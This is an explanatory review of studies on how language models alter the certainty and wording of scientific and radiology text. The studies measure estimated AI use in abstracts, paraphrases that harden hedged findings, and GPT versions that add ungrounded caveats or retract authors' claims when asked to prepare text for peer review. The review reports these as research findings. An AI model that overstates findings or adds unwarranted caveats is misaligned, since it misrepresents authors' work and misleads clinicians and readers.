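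| Electrical engineering abstracts | Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | 18.0% of sentences |
| Abstracts in 15 Nature journals | Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | 8.9% of sentences |
| Mathematics abstracts | Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | 7.7% of sentences |
| PubMed abstracts | Kobak and colleagues | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Open-access biomedical abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | 31% of abstracts |
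| Open-access biomedical abstracts | Holzwarth and colleagues | December 2025 | 68% of abstracts |

The first four rows count sentences, so they aren't directly comparable with the rest. If 22.5% of sentences come from a model, it might have rewritten every sentence in 22.5% of abstracts, or about two sentences in every nine-sentence abstract. In the second case, almost every computer science abstract would contain some AI wording.

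Liang and colleagues also had a model proofread abstracts, and their estimate rose by only about one percentage point. This low sensitivity to proofreading is useful for measuring substantial rewriting, but it is a drawback for studying expressed certainty, because a model can delete a "may" while correcting punctuation.

The results also depend on how researchers produce the AI text. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, estimated the share for computer science abstracts at about 35% in early 2024, while Liang and colleagues' method gave about 18%. Geng and Trotta asked GPT-3.5 to "revise the following sentences" rather than write from an outline. In the worked example, such a choice could double the estimate. If the simulated AI text contains the chosen words 60% of the time instead of 90%, the same observed rise implies a share of (0.42 − 0.30)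 / (0.60 − 0.30), or 40%. Scientists surely use many different prompts, and no one knows which.

In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) try to deal with this by jointly estimating the shares of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each with a short and a long prompt. They conclude that scientists use a changing mix of models, so an estimate based on one model and one prompt will go out of date.

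### How much the words have shifted

Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked 12 words in six scholarly databases and in over 2.4 million full texts from PubMed Central. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of publications using "delve" rose by as much as 1,500%, "underscore" by as much as 1,000% and "intricate" by as much as 700%. These percentages are large partly because the words were so rare. In mathematics, "delve" rose more than thirtyfold, but only from 0.02% of publications to 0.72%. The rise in "underscore" was more substantial, from 3.6% of publications in PubMed Central to about 20%.

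The words also began to appear together in the same papers. In 2022, the use of "underscore" in a paper's full text was almost uncorrelated with the use of "pivotal" (0.03), but by 2024 the correlation was 0.45. A shared source, such as a language model, would produce this pattern, while there would be little reason to expect it if each word had come into fashion separately.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14,484 words drawn from a general list of English words, rather than words AI is already known to favour. In 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, they found that 796 words surged after 2022, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined. The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics, which matches the order in Liang and colleagues' estimates. In preprints, the rate of 20 of the surging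 words rose about as much in the body of the paper (131%) as in abstracts (128%) between 2015 and 2025.

Bekkerman and colleagues found few other breaks with earlier trends. For instance, the trend in the variety of words within papers did not change significantly in any of the five fields they studied. But they had only three yearly data points after 2022, so they could have missed a moderate change. They also did not measure hedging.

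The same kinds of words have spread on the wider web. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases, including "crucial", "tapestry" and "vibrant", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Use of this "AI vocabulary" rose from 11.94 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26.02 in early 2026. In a 500-word article, that is an increase from about 0.6 such words to 1.3, which few readers would notice.

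### Why the markers fade

"Delve" is no longer a good sign of ChatGPT use because it became too well known as one. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked monthly word use in preprint abstracts and found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in April 2024. Researchers had publicly identified such words as typical of ChatGPT in March and April. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, perhaps because the word is too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

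Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding the notorious words. The decline in their use began before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, though others had attributed it to that model. Authors can delete a suspicious word themselves or tell the model not to use it. When Geng and Trotta told a model not to use four words, it used them less often but didn't drop them completely.

Newer models have probably added to the decline since then. Geng and colleagues had models of different ages rewrite the same abstracts, and the newer ones had mostly stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The word "together" first became rarer in real abstracts and then quickly more common, probably because older models tended to remove it and newer ones tend to add it. According to Bekkerman and colleagues, "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025.

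Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of AI use in abstracts rose from 31% to 53% in the same year that use of "delve" collapsed. They could still measure the increase because their list has hundreds of words, including some that authors are unlikely to avoid, such as "these" and "potential". A short list of famous words would have wrongly suggested that AI use was falling.

Word counts from the web can mislead in a similar way. AI vocabulary had already reached 21.42 uses per 10,000 words by late 2023, and it rose by only about a fifth by early 2026, with a small dip at the end. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged more than tripled, from 2.8% to 9.4%. The two measures cover different sets of pages, since the word counts leave out older ones, but the difference in growth is large. Em dashes were slightly rarer in late 2024 than in early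 2023 and then more than doubled by early 2026, so a researcher who relied on them would have dated the spread of AI text about two years too late.

### Polish, emphasis and certainty

Most of these words have little to do with how sure an author is. "Crucial" and "pivotal" mean important, "intricate" means complicated, and "additionally" only joins two sentences. None of the 27 items in the web vocabulary is a hedge.

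Other changes make writing more formal but no more confident, such as replacing "we used a survey" with "we utilized a survey". Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared over 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. "Use" gave way to "utilize", "good" to "comprehensive" and "then" to "subsequently". They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from older papers, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used, and confirmed that the model makes this kind of change.

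A few of the words affect how certain a sentence sounds, but not all in the same direction. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "establish" and "confirm" surged while "show" declined, and "the results establish that the drug works" sounds firmer than "the results show that the drug works". But "potential" had one of the largest gaps in PubMed, and "a potential treatment" is more cautious than "a treatment". Even for these words, the effect is unclear without the surrounding sentence, since biologists also establish cell lines, authors write that future trials must confirm a result, and neurons have action potentials.

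The spread of these words shows that models have reworded a large part of recent scientific writing, but expressed certainty could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The excess-vocabulary method was also poorly suited to detecting a loss of hedges. Kobak and colleagues left out all words of fewer than four letters, which excluded "may". They also searched only for words that had become more common, so they would have missed a drop in "might" or "possibly".

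## Measuring what one rewrite does to a claim

Researchers have to compare a sentence with its rewrite to find out whether a model made a claim firmer or weaker. Belem and colleagues did this for almost 12,000 rewrites of scientific findings and radiology sentences. The models generally raised certainty, but there were exceptions, including OpenAI's larger models when they rewrote findings as news.

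### From a possible cause to a stated one

One of the sentences comes from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist saw more empty space than usual behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one of several possible explanations. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to COPD. Both versions mention the same observation and disease, but a doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating COPD too early.

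To describe such changes in general, Belem and colleagues write c for the expressed certainty of a text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the certainty difference as:

certainty difference = c(rewrite) − c(source)

If the radiologist's sentence rated 0.4 and the paraphrase 0.9, the difference would be +0.5. A negative difference would mean the paraphrase sounds less sure than the source.

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites whose certainty difference isn't zero. It has an upward part (the share of rewrites that sound more certain) and a downward part (the share that sound less certain). The ratio of the upward part to the downward part is above 1 if the model raises certainty more often than it lowers it.

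A model that distorts more findings doesn't necessarily have a higher ratio of firmer to weaker ones. Out of every 100 scientific findings, Qwen3 made about 33 firmer and 17 weaker, so its distortion was 50% and its ratio was 2. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, made about 33 firmer and 33 weaker. Its distortion was higher, at 67%, but its ratio was 1.

"Distortion" here means a departure from the source, not necessarily from the evidence. As *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out, an added qualification can correct an overclaim or introduce a doubt that was not in the source.

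### Using a model as the judge

Earlier researchers had trained classifiers to score the certainty of one sentence at a time. Belem and colleagues found that these classifiers often missed increases in certainty because they gave hedged sentences almost the highest possible score. One classifier scored a sentence at 0.997 with "suggested" and at 0.999 with "strongly support".

They therefore had another model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. They labeled them Text A and Text B without indicating which was the original. The model reasoned about the wording of each, then chose one of five answers about which sounded more confident: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.

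Models sometimes favour a text because of its position, so the judge repeats the comparison with the order reversed. If both answers favour the same text but differ in strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair goes into a separate "inconsistent" category. This happened with 7 to 13% of the paraphrased scientific findings and 10 to 18% of the news versions, depending on the model that wrote them.

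To check the judge against people, the team recruited 129 American adults with university degrees, who each compared 20 of 240 pairs on the same five-point scale. The team measured how well each person's answers matched the average answer of the others, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. People averaged 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47, so the judge's answers matched the group's more closely than a typical member's did.

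That is a fairly low standard, because agreement between people was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Readers will therefore often disagree about whether a particular rewrite changed the certainty of a claim. Averages over hundreds of rewrites are more reliable because individual disagreements partly cancel out.

The correlation also can't confirm how often certainty changes, because a judge could rank the pairs exactly as people do and still report a difference in far too many of them. The team's earlier test on artificial pairs is more useful for checking this. Among 100 pairs designed to be equally certain, the judge reported a difference in 13 and gave contradictory answers on another 25. It detected the change in 99 of 100 pairs where the second text was less certain, and in 91 of 100 where it was more certain.

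These figures allow a rough correction with the formula researchers use for AI detectors. With a false-positive rate of 13% and an average detection rate of 95%, a measured distortion of 37.5% would become (0.375 − 0.13) / (0.95 − 0.13), or about 30%. A measured 64% would become 62%. The correction is approximate because the test used a slightly different prompt and pairs that differed by just a few words. Real paraphrases change much more of the sentence, which might raise the judge's false-positive rate.

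The pairs that people rated were all scientific, so nobody has checked the judge's verdicts on radiology sentences in the same way.

### How often certainty changed

The scientific material was 397 one-sentence findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Each model paraphrased them and also rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. The medical material was 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, which each model paraphrased and also simplified. The table gives the share of rewrites that changed the source's certainty, then the ratio of increases to decreases.

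| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: news | Radiology: paraphrase | Radiology: simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
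| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of these changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only the news versions that the judge called "clearly" more or less certain, distortion fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. A typical change is therefore closer to replacing "show" with "demonstrate" than to turning a guess into a fact. Among the clear changes, four of the five models still made more increases in certainty than decreases.

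Certainty changed less often in radiology than in science. Belem and colleagues suggest that models have seen many similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar wording, whereas an observation about one patient is new to them. But differences in the prompts could easily explain some of the gap. The prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, which practically forces the model to replace "may" or "suggests". The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the prompt for simplified radiology versions included an instruction to preserve all clinical information.

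An author who wants a smoother draft rarely asks a model to avoid her own phrases, so ordinary editing might change fewer claims than the paraphrase figures suggest. Asking a model to preserve certainty also reduces distortion, though it doesn't eliminate it.

Even so, asking for a light edit doesn't guarantee one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each. The models substantially changed the essays' meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps", though it also added a condition about when the country would be ready. The researchers measured changes in meaning and style but not in expressed certainty,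 so this one example doesn't show how often grammar edits remove hedges.

### Which way certainty moved

In science, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, while the other three models raised it more often. In radiology, all the models except Llama raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and GPT-5.4-nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it. Llama lowered it more often.

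The result for Llama depends on the judge. Belem and colleagues repeated the measurements with one of the older classifiers. It detected fewer changes overall, but by this measure Llama raised certainty in both science and radiology. Across the two science tasks, the classifier detected about twice as many increases as decreases for every model except GPT-5.4-nano. This is good evidence that the upward tendency is real, because the older classifiers tend to miss increases. The classifier is less helpful for radiology because it was trained on ratings of scientific sentences.

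Models might also raise certainty more often because the original sentences were mostly hedged. A very tentative sentence has little room to become weaker (a floor effect), just as one that already sounds completely sure can't become surer (a ceiling effect). Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they sounded uncertain, and such sentences make up a much smaller share of a typical report.

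To check this, Belem and colleagues had the judge compare the source sentences with one another, ranked them by certainty, and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter. If floor and ceiling effects were the only cause, models should raise certainty in the first group about as often as they lower it in the second. In science, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50 to 75% of the least certain findings, but models lowered it in only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, models raised certainty in 25 to 30% of the least certain sentences, and every model except Llama lowered it in less than 16% of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20% of the scientific findings that already sounded most certain.

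Even with equal groups, however, it may be easier for a rewrite to raise certainty than to lower it. A model can strengthen "could possibly represent a mass" by dropping a word or two, but to weaken "The right lung is clear", one of the most certain sentences, it would have to invent a doubt. A model that dropped words at random would therefore raise certainty more often than it lowered it, even with no bias toward confident prose.

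Shortening explains part of the increase, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound surer. But several models also raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of the news versions that were within one word of the original length. A model can do this by replacing a hedge with a stronger word. For example, Claude Haiku turned findings that "provide evidence" for a treatment into something that "Scientists have discovered".

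### Larger models

The five models in the main comparison were mostly small or inexpensive. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. In news rewriting, the larger Claude and Gemini models changed certainty less often than the smaller ones, though the largest Claude model still changed it in more than half of cases. The direction of the change varied more between companies than between model sizes.

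| Model, rewriting findings as news | Changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% | 15.1% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

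GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash raised it about two and a half times as often as it lowered it. If a newspaper switched from GPT-5.4 to Gemini, its science stories could therefore tend to gain certainty in rewriting instead of losing it. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it might rate text from other OpenAI models differently. But the older classifier also showed that GPT-5.4-mini lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

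The effect of a rewrite also depends on the task. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased radiology sentences, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in only 2.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually raised certainty in news, but in radiology it lowered certainty slightly more often than it raised it. Because the same model can shift certainty in opposite directions on different material, none of these models is simply overconfident or cautious.

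Belem and colleagues ran the experiments between March and May 2026, so models released since then may behave differently.

### Whole abstracts

People usually give a model a whole passage, so Belem and colleagues also tested 500 abstracts published in 2020, before AI editing was common. Each of the original five models paraphrased every abstract and summarised its main findings in one sentence. The judge first matched each claim in the abstract with its counterpart in the rewrite, then compared how certain the two sounded.

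Between 15.0 and 24.8% of the matched claims changed, a lower rate than for single sentences, but most of the changes made the claim firmer. Changes that made a claim firmer were 3.1 times as frequent as those that made it weaker for GPT-5.4-nano, 3.6 times for Llama, 6.3 times for Qwen3, 10.8 times for Gemini and 11.3 times for Claude. If Claude rewrote abstracts containing 100 such claims, about 21 would become firmer and 2 weaker.

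Of the experiments, this one is the closest to what researchers do with their own papers, but its method is the least tested. No human checked the judge's verdicts on abstracts, and the judge could match a claim with the wrong sentence. The results also combine paraphrases with one-sentence summaries. A summary has to omit most of the abstract, and hedges are easy to cut, so the ratio for paraphrases alone could well be lower. The paraphrase prompt asked for about the same length and an academic tone, so it is more like a request to polish a draft than the summary prompt is.

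In whole sections of radiology reports, models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of sentences. Three models raised certainty more than twice as often as they lowered it, while Llama again lowered it slightly more often than it raised it. Each report had at least one sentence that sounded uncertain, but most of the other sentences were plain descriptions with no hedge to remove.

### Five rewrites in a row

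A draft may go through a model more than once, for instance if an author polishes it, a co-author shortens it and a press officer turns it into a release. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase its own paraphrase, and so on up to five times. The judge compared each version with the original.

With scientific findings, most changes in certainty came with the first paraphrase, and the rates levelled off after that. With radiology sentences, the share that sounded surer than the original kept growing, rising for Claude Haiku from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that sounded less sure barely changed for any model.

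Radiology sentences may drift for longer because they have more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 hedging expressions per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A model can also weaken the same hedge in steps. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) was rewritten to say that the effusions "may be present", and then that they "are present". Each change looks minor, so someone who compared each version only with the previous one might approve them all.

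The difference in hedging doesn't prove that this is the cause, because radiology sentences differ from scientific findings in many other ways. Real drafts also pass through different models, and people edit them between rewrites.

### Comparison with human writers

Journalists strengthen scientific claims too, as the British studies of press releases showed. The collection of scientific findings also includes a human-written news version of each one, so Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on those. By its ratings, 23.9% of them differed from the original finding in certainty, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the five models' versions.

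This suggests that models change certainty more often than journalists do, but the two groups weren't doing the same task. The models saw one sentence and had to turn it into one sentence of news. The journalists could read the whole paper, interview its authors and use the surrounding paragraphs to explain what was uncertain. Editors also reviewed their stories.

The way the researchers chose the pairs may also have favoured the journalists. They kept only findings whose news version people had rated as a close match in content. If raters gave lower scores to news sentences that overstated a finding, the worst human versions would have dropped out of the sample. The models' versions did not have to pass this filter. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and instructions.

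Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, made a somewhat fairer comparison, but of how broad conclusions are rather than how certain they sound. For example, changing "the drug reduced pain in 60% of participants" to "the drug reduces pain" turns a claim about the people in one trial into a general one. They compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reviews new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly in breadth from the articles.

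The experts and the models still worked from different instructions, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that are now old. Their results on breadth also show a different pattern across companies from the results on certainty. Claude models came closest to the breadth of the original abstracts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the models that changed certainty most often in news. A model that preserves who a finding applies to may still change how certain the finding sounds.

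### Why models might change certainty

A model chooses its words partly at random, so some changes could be accidental. Belem and colleagues tested this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero, so that the model always chose the most probable next word. Distortion in scientific sentences rose by 9 to 20%, and most of the additional changes made the sentences sound more certain. The tendency to sound surer therefore seems to be part of the models' most probable wording. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at a more typical setting, so lowering the temperature may make conclusions less broad while distorting certainty more.

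Another possibility is that a model strengthens claims it agrees with and weakens those it doubts. Belem and colleagues asked the models what they believed about each scientific finding and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. They found almost no correlation (about −0.1). This makes belief an unlikely explanation, although a model's direct answers may not capture everything that affects its writing.

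Models may instead have learned the habits of particular kinds of writing. Science journalists often drop hedges, while radiologists have standard phrases for degrees of doubt. This fits the high distortion in news and the lower rates in radiology. It also fits the models' wording, since Claude and Gemini often adopted openings typical of science news, such as "Researchers have", while GPT-5.4-nano usually kept phrases like "We find". But habits from news can't explain why models also raised certainty when they paraphrased scientific findings, since academic writing has a strong tradition of hedging.

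Post-training could explain a more general preference for firm wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after training on human ratings. When asked to answer questions and express their confidence, the models used more hedges than boosters before this training and the reverse afterward.

They also examined a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers and then scores a language model's answers during post-training. It gave plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" an average score of 4.03, answers with a booster 0.82 and answers with a hedge −1.86. The human choices it learned from showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The raters seem to have disliked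 hedges without particularly liking boosters, which would encourage a model to turn "may cause" into "causes" but not into "clearly causes".

Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer carried that introduction, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

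None of these experiments involved rewriting. A hedge in a draft, such as "may", describes the author's evidence, whereas "I'm not sure" in a model's answer describes the model's own uncertainty. A better-informed model might not need to say "I'm not sure", but knowing more about geography or medicine gives it no reason to remove the author's "may". Developers could in principle train a model to answer directly and still preserve an author's hedges. To find out whether post-training causes the change, someone would need to have a model rewrite the same drafts before and after post-training.

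Post-training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to prefer answers that another language model had rated more highly. Afterwards, a larger share of its answers contained hedges on all three sets of test questions. On one set, its use of phrases like "appears to be" almost doubled, from 649 to 1,252. Whether post-training increases or reduces hedging may therefore depend on which answers the raters score highly. This could help explain why GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted the confidence of scientific news in opposite directions.

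## Checking when rewriting makes text less confident

Rewriting can also make text less confident. When someone asks a recent GPT model to prepare a paragraph for peer review, the model often adds caveats and limits the author's conclusions to the cases tested, and it sometimes denies those conclusions. It adds no caveats when asked only to polish the paragraph. Whether rewriting makes text more or less confident therefore depends on the request as well as the model.

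### Revising a paragraph for peer review

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, by Liao, Huang and colleagues, describes an experiment on 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. In these paragraphs, the writers take a position, for example by explaining what is new about their work or what their results mean. Eight GPT versions and four models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI each revised every paragraph, seeing only its text and a note saying where it appeared in the paper. The prompt mentioned a submission to a top conference and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review".

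The team counted ungrounded qualifications, which are caveats added in revision without support from the material given to the writer. Suppose a paragraph describes a translation method that beat its rivals in German but only tied with them in Finnish. A new sentence pointing out the tie would be grounded, but "The gains may come from longer training" would be ungrounded if the paragraph has no information about training time.

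To find such caveats, another model compared every sentence with the original paragraph. It counted statements about what the results do not show, doubts that the original never raised, and vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings". The team tested this model by planting sentences of known types in the originals. It flagged 97% of the planted ungrounded caveats, and wrongly flagged 6% of the planted claims and grounded limitations.

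Counting caveats misses claims that a revision weakens without adding a caveat, so the coder also listed the 482 claims in the originals and tracked each one. A claim counts as softened if the revision makes it more tentative or confines it to the tested settings. It counts as retracted if the revision explicitly denies it as originally stated.

The table gives the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words for a plain request to polish and for the peer-review request. It then gives the share of claims softened and retracted under the peer-review request. The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.

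| Model | Polish | Peer review | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 15% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 20% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.02 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
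| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.06 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

The original paragraphs averaged 128 words. At GPT-6-astra's rate, a paragraph of that length would contain about 1.2 ungrounded qualifications, while at the authors' own rate one paragraph in 20 would contain any. Given the same request, the Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none. Grok added some, mostly in discussion paragraphs.

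GPT-6-astra was the only model that retracted claims more than occasionally. For example, one paper attributed a result to some datasets being simpler, which made the important words easier to find. GPT-5.5 left this explanation unchanged and added "across the evaluated configurations" to another sentence. GPT-6-astra wrote that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret".

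The GPT versions from 5.1 onwards ran with a high reasoning setting, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. This setting may explain part of the rise across versions, but the steepest increases came after GPT-5.4, among versions that all used it.

These rates also leave out any claims that revisions strengthened. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% of claims, but if it strengthened more than that, its revisions could still have sounded more confident on average. This is much less likely for GPT-6-astra, which softened or retracted almost half of the claims.

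### Which requests bring caveats

To find out what triggers the caveats, the team gave six of the models the same paragraphs with seven wordings of the request, and later tested two more wordings on three of those models. Requests to polish the text never produced more caveats than the authors' own text had, even when the prompt mentioned a top conference. Asking the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and led even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to add caveats.

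GPT-6-astra seems to soften and retract more claims when the prompt implies criticism than when it only raises the stakes. When asked to maximize the paper's chance of acceptance, the model softened 20% of claims and retracted 0.8%. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under review, it softened 33% and retracted 6.0%.

Prompts that don't mention reviewers can also make a model add ungrounded qualifications. GPT-6-astra added 0.61 per 100 words when asked for scientific accuracy, compared with 0.77 for a peer-review request run at the same time. The rate was 0.39 when the prompt asked it to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted. With that prompt, the model still softened 31% of the claims, though it could see only one paragraph of the evidence.

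The effect was larger when a model had actual criticism to answer. In another experiment, models listed a paragraph's weaknesses as a peer reviewer would, then revised the paragraph to address them, with no new experiments allowed. After one round, three recent GPT versions had retracted 11 to 25% of the authors' claims, while Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. For example, one paper said a network had "better stability properties", and a GPT model revised the text to explicitly disclaim this. By the third round, paragraphs were two to three times their original length. When the models only polished a paragraph three times in a row, the number of caveats stayed at the authors' level.

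Authors regularly ask for this kind of help when they answer reviewers, and models now write some of the reviews too. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, were AI-generated. They found that AI reviews gave the same papers slightly higher scores than human reviews did, 4.43 on average against 4.13. The AI reviews were also 84% more likely to comment on scalability, meaning whether a method would still work on larger problems. Some of those comments were praise. But if a reviewer complains about scalability and the author can't run new experiments, the author can do little except add a caveat.

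Business writing shows a similar pattern. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short project drafts into "rigorous" reports for a supervisor. The prompt did not mention a reviewer, yet the reports contained 59 new defensive statements. For example, one draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The report added that delivering the technology would not alone prove that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had suggested it would. When Chang told the model that it need not consider doubts absent from the draft, the number of new defensive statements fell to one.

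The experiment shows that the pattern also occurs outside academic papers, though Chang used only one model to judge the reports. Chang also always asked for a "rigorous" report, so the experiment doesn't show what a plain request to expand a draft would do.

### Polishing can still remove hedges

A polished paragraph with no new caveats may still sound more confident than the original if the rewrite deleted a "may", and counting added caveats would miss that deletion. To look for deletions, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, wrote three suitably hedged paragraphs about invented results and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal".

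All 45 revisions made the text's claims stronger by removing hedges, adding superlatives or adding numbers that the data did not support. In 30 revisions, GPT-4o-mini removed 96 hedges and added 54 superlatives or similar promotional words. In the other 15, GPT-5.2 removed 55 hedges, almost four per revision, but added only two promotional words.

GPT-5.2 also took part in the peer-review experiment, where it softened 24% of claims. The same model can therefore weaken claims for a reviewer and strengthen them for an author who wants a compelling paper. But asking for a "compelling" paper is close to asking for stronger wording, and three invented paragraphs are a very small sample, so the result for authors doesn't show how many hedges a model removes when someone just asks it to polish a paragraph.

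### Correction or clutter

A model that sees only one paragraph of a paper can add a caveat without any basis that turns out to be correct. To see how often this happened in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, two PhD students read the full source papers and judged how GPT-6-astra had changed 58 claims. They did not know which model had made the revisions or what the prompt was. The prompt had asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and the coder had marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted.

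The students agreed that 48 of the claims had changed, and both considered 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They judged all 20 changes to claims that the paper overstated or contradicted to be warranted, and all four changes to claims that the paper supported to be unnecessary.

Both students classed 18 of the changes as retractions, and they judged 13 of these warranted and one unnecessary. Eight of the 18 concerned overstated or contradicted claims, eight concerned the authors' explanations of their results, and none concerned a claim that both students found supported. For example, retracting the explanation about simpler datasets was warranted because the paper had never separated the length of the texts from their other differences.

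The added caveats were less useful. The students judged 60 ungrounded caveats, 36 written by GPT-6-astra and the rest by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. They agreed that 36 of the 60 were redundant, 16 were warranted and three were wrong. A redundant caveat is true but tells a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited or hedged the claim.

A drop in expressed certainty can therefore reflect better calibration or just added hedging. If a model removes an explanation that the evidence never supported, the paper's calibration improves. If it adds "these results do not establish general superiority" to a paragraph that never claimed they did, the text becomes longer and sounds less sure without telling readers anything more about the evidence.

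The check covers retractions much better than softened claims, although GPT-6-astra softened almost five times as many claims as it retracted when given the original peer-review request. The team tried to fill this gap by having a model judge all 482 claims against a summary of each paper's evidence. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts because two other students checked 12 of its "overstated" labels and did not both confirm any of them. Most of the fall in confidence could therefore be either correction or excessive caution.

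The retraction rate is also uncertain. The coder found retractions in 46 of the 58 cases, while at least one of the students found one in 28, and both did in only 18. But two other models that repeated the tracking on a sample found more retractions than the original coder. GPT-6-astra retracted the most in every model's results.

### Neutral essays

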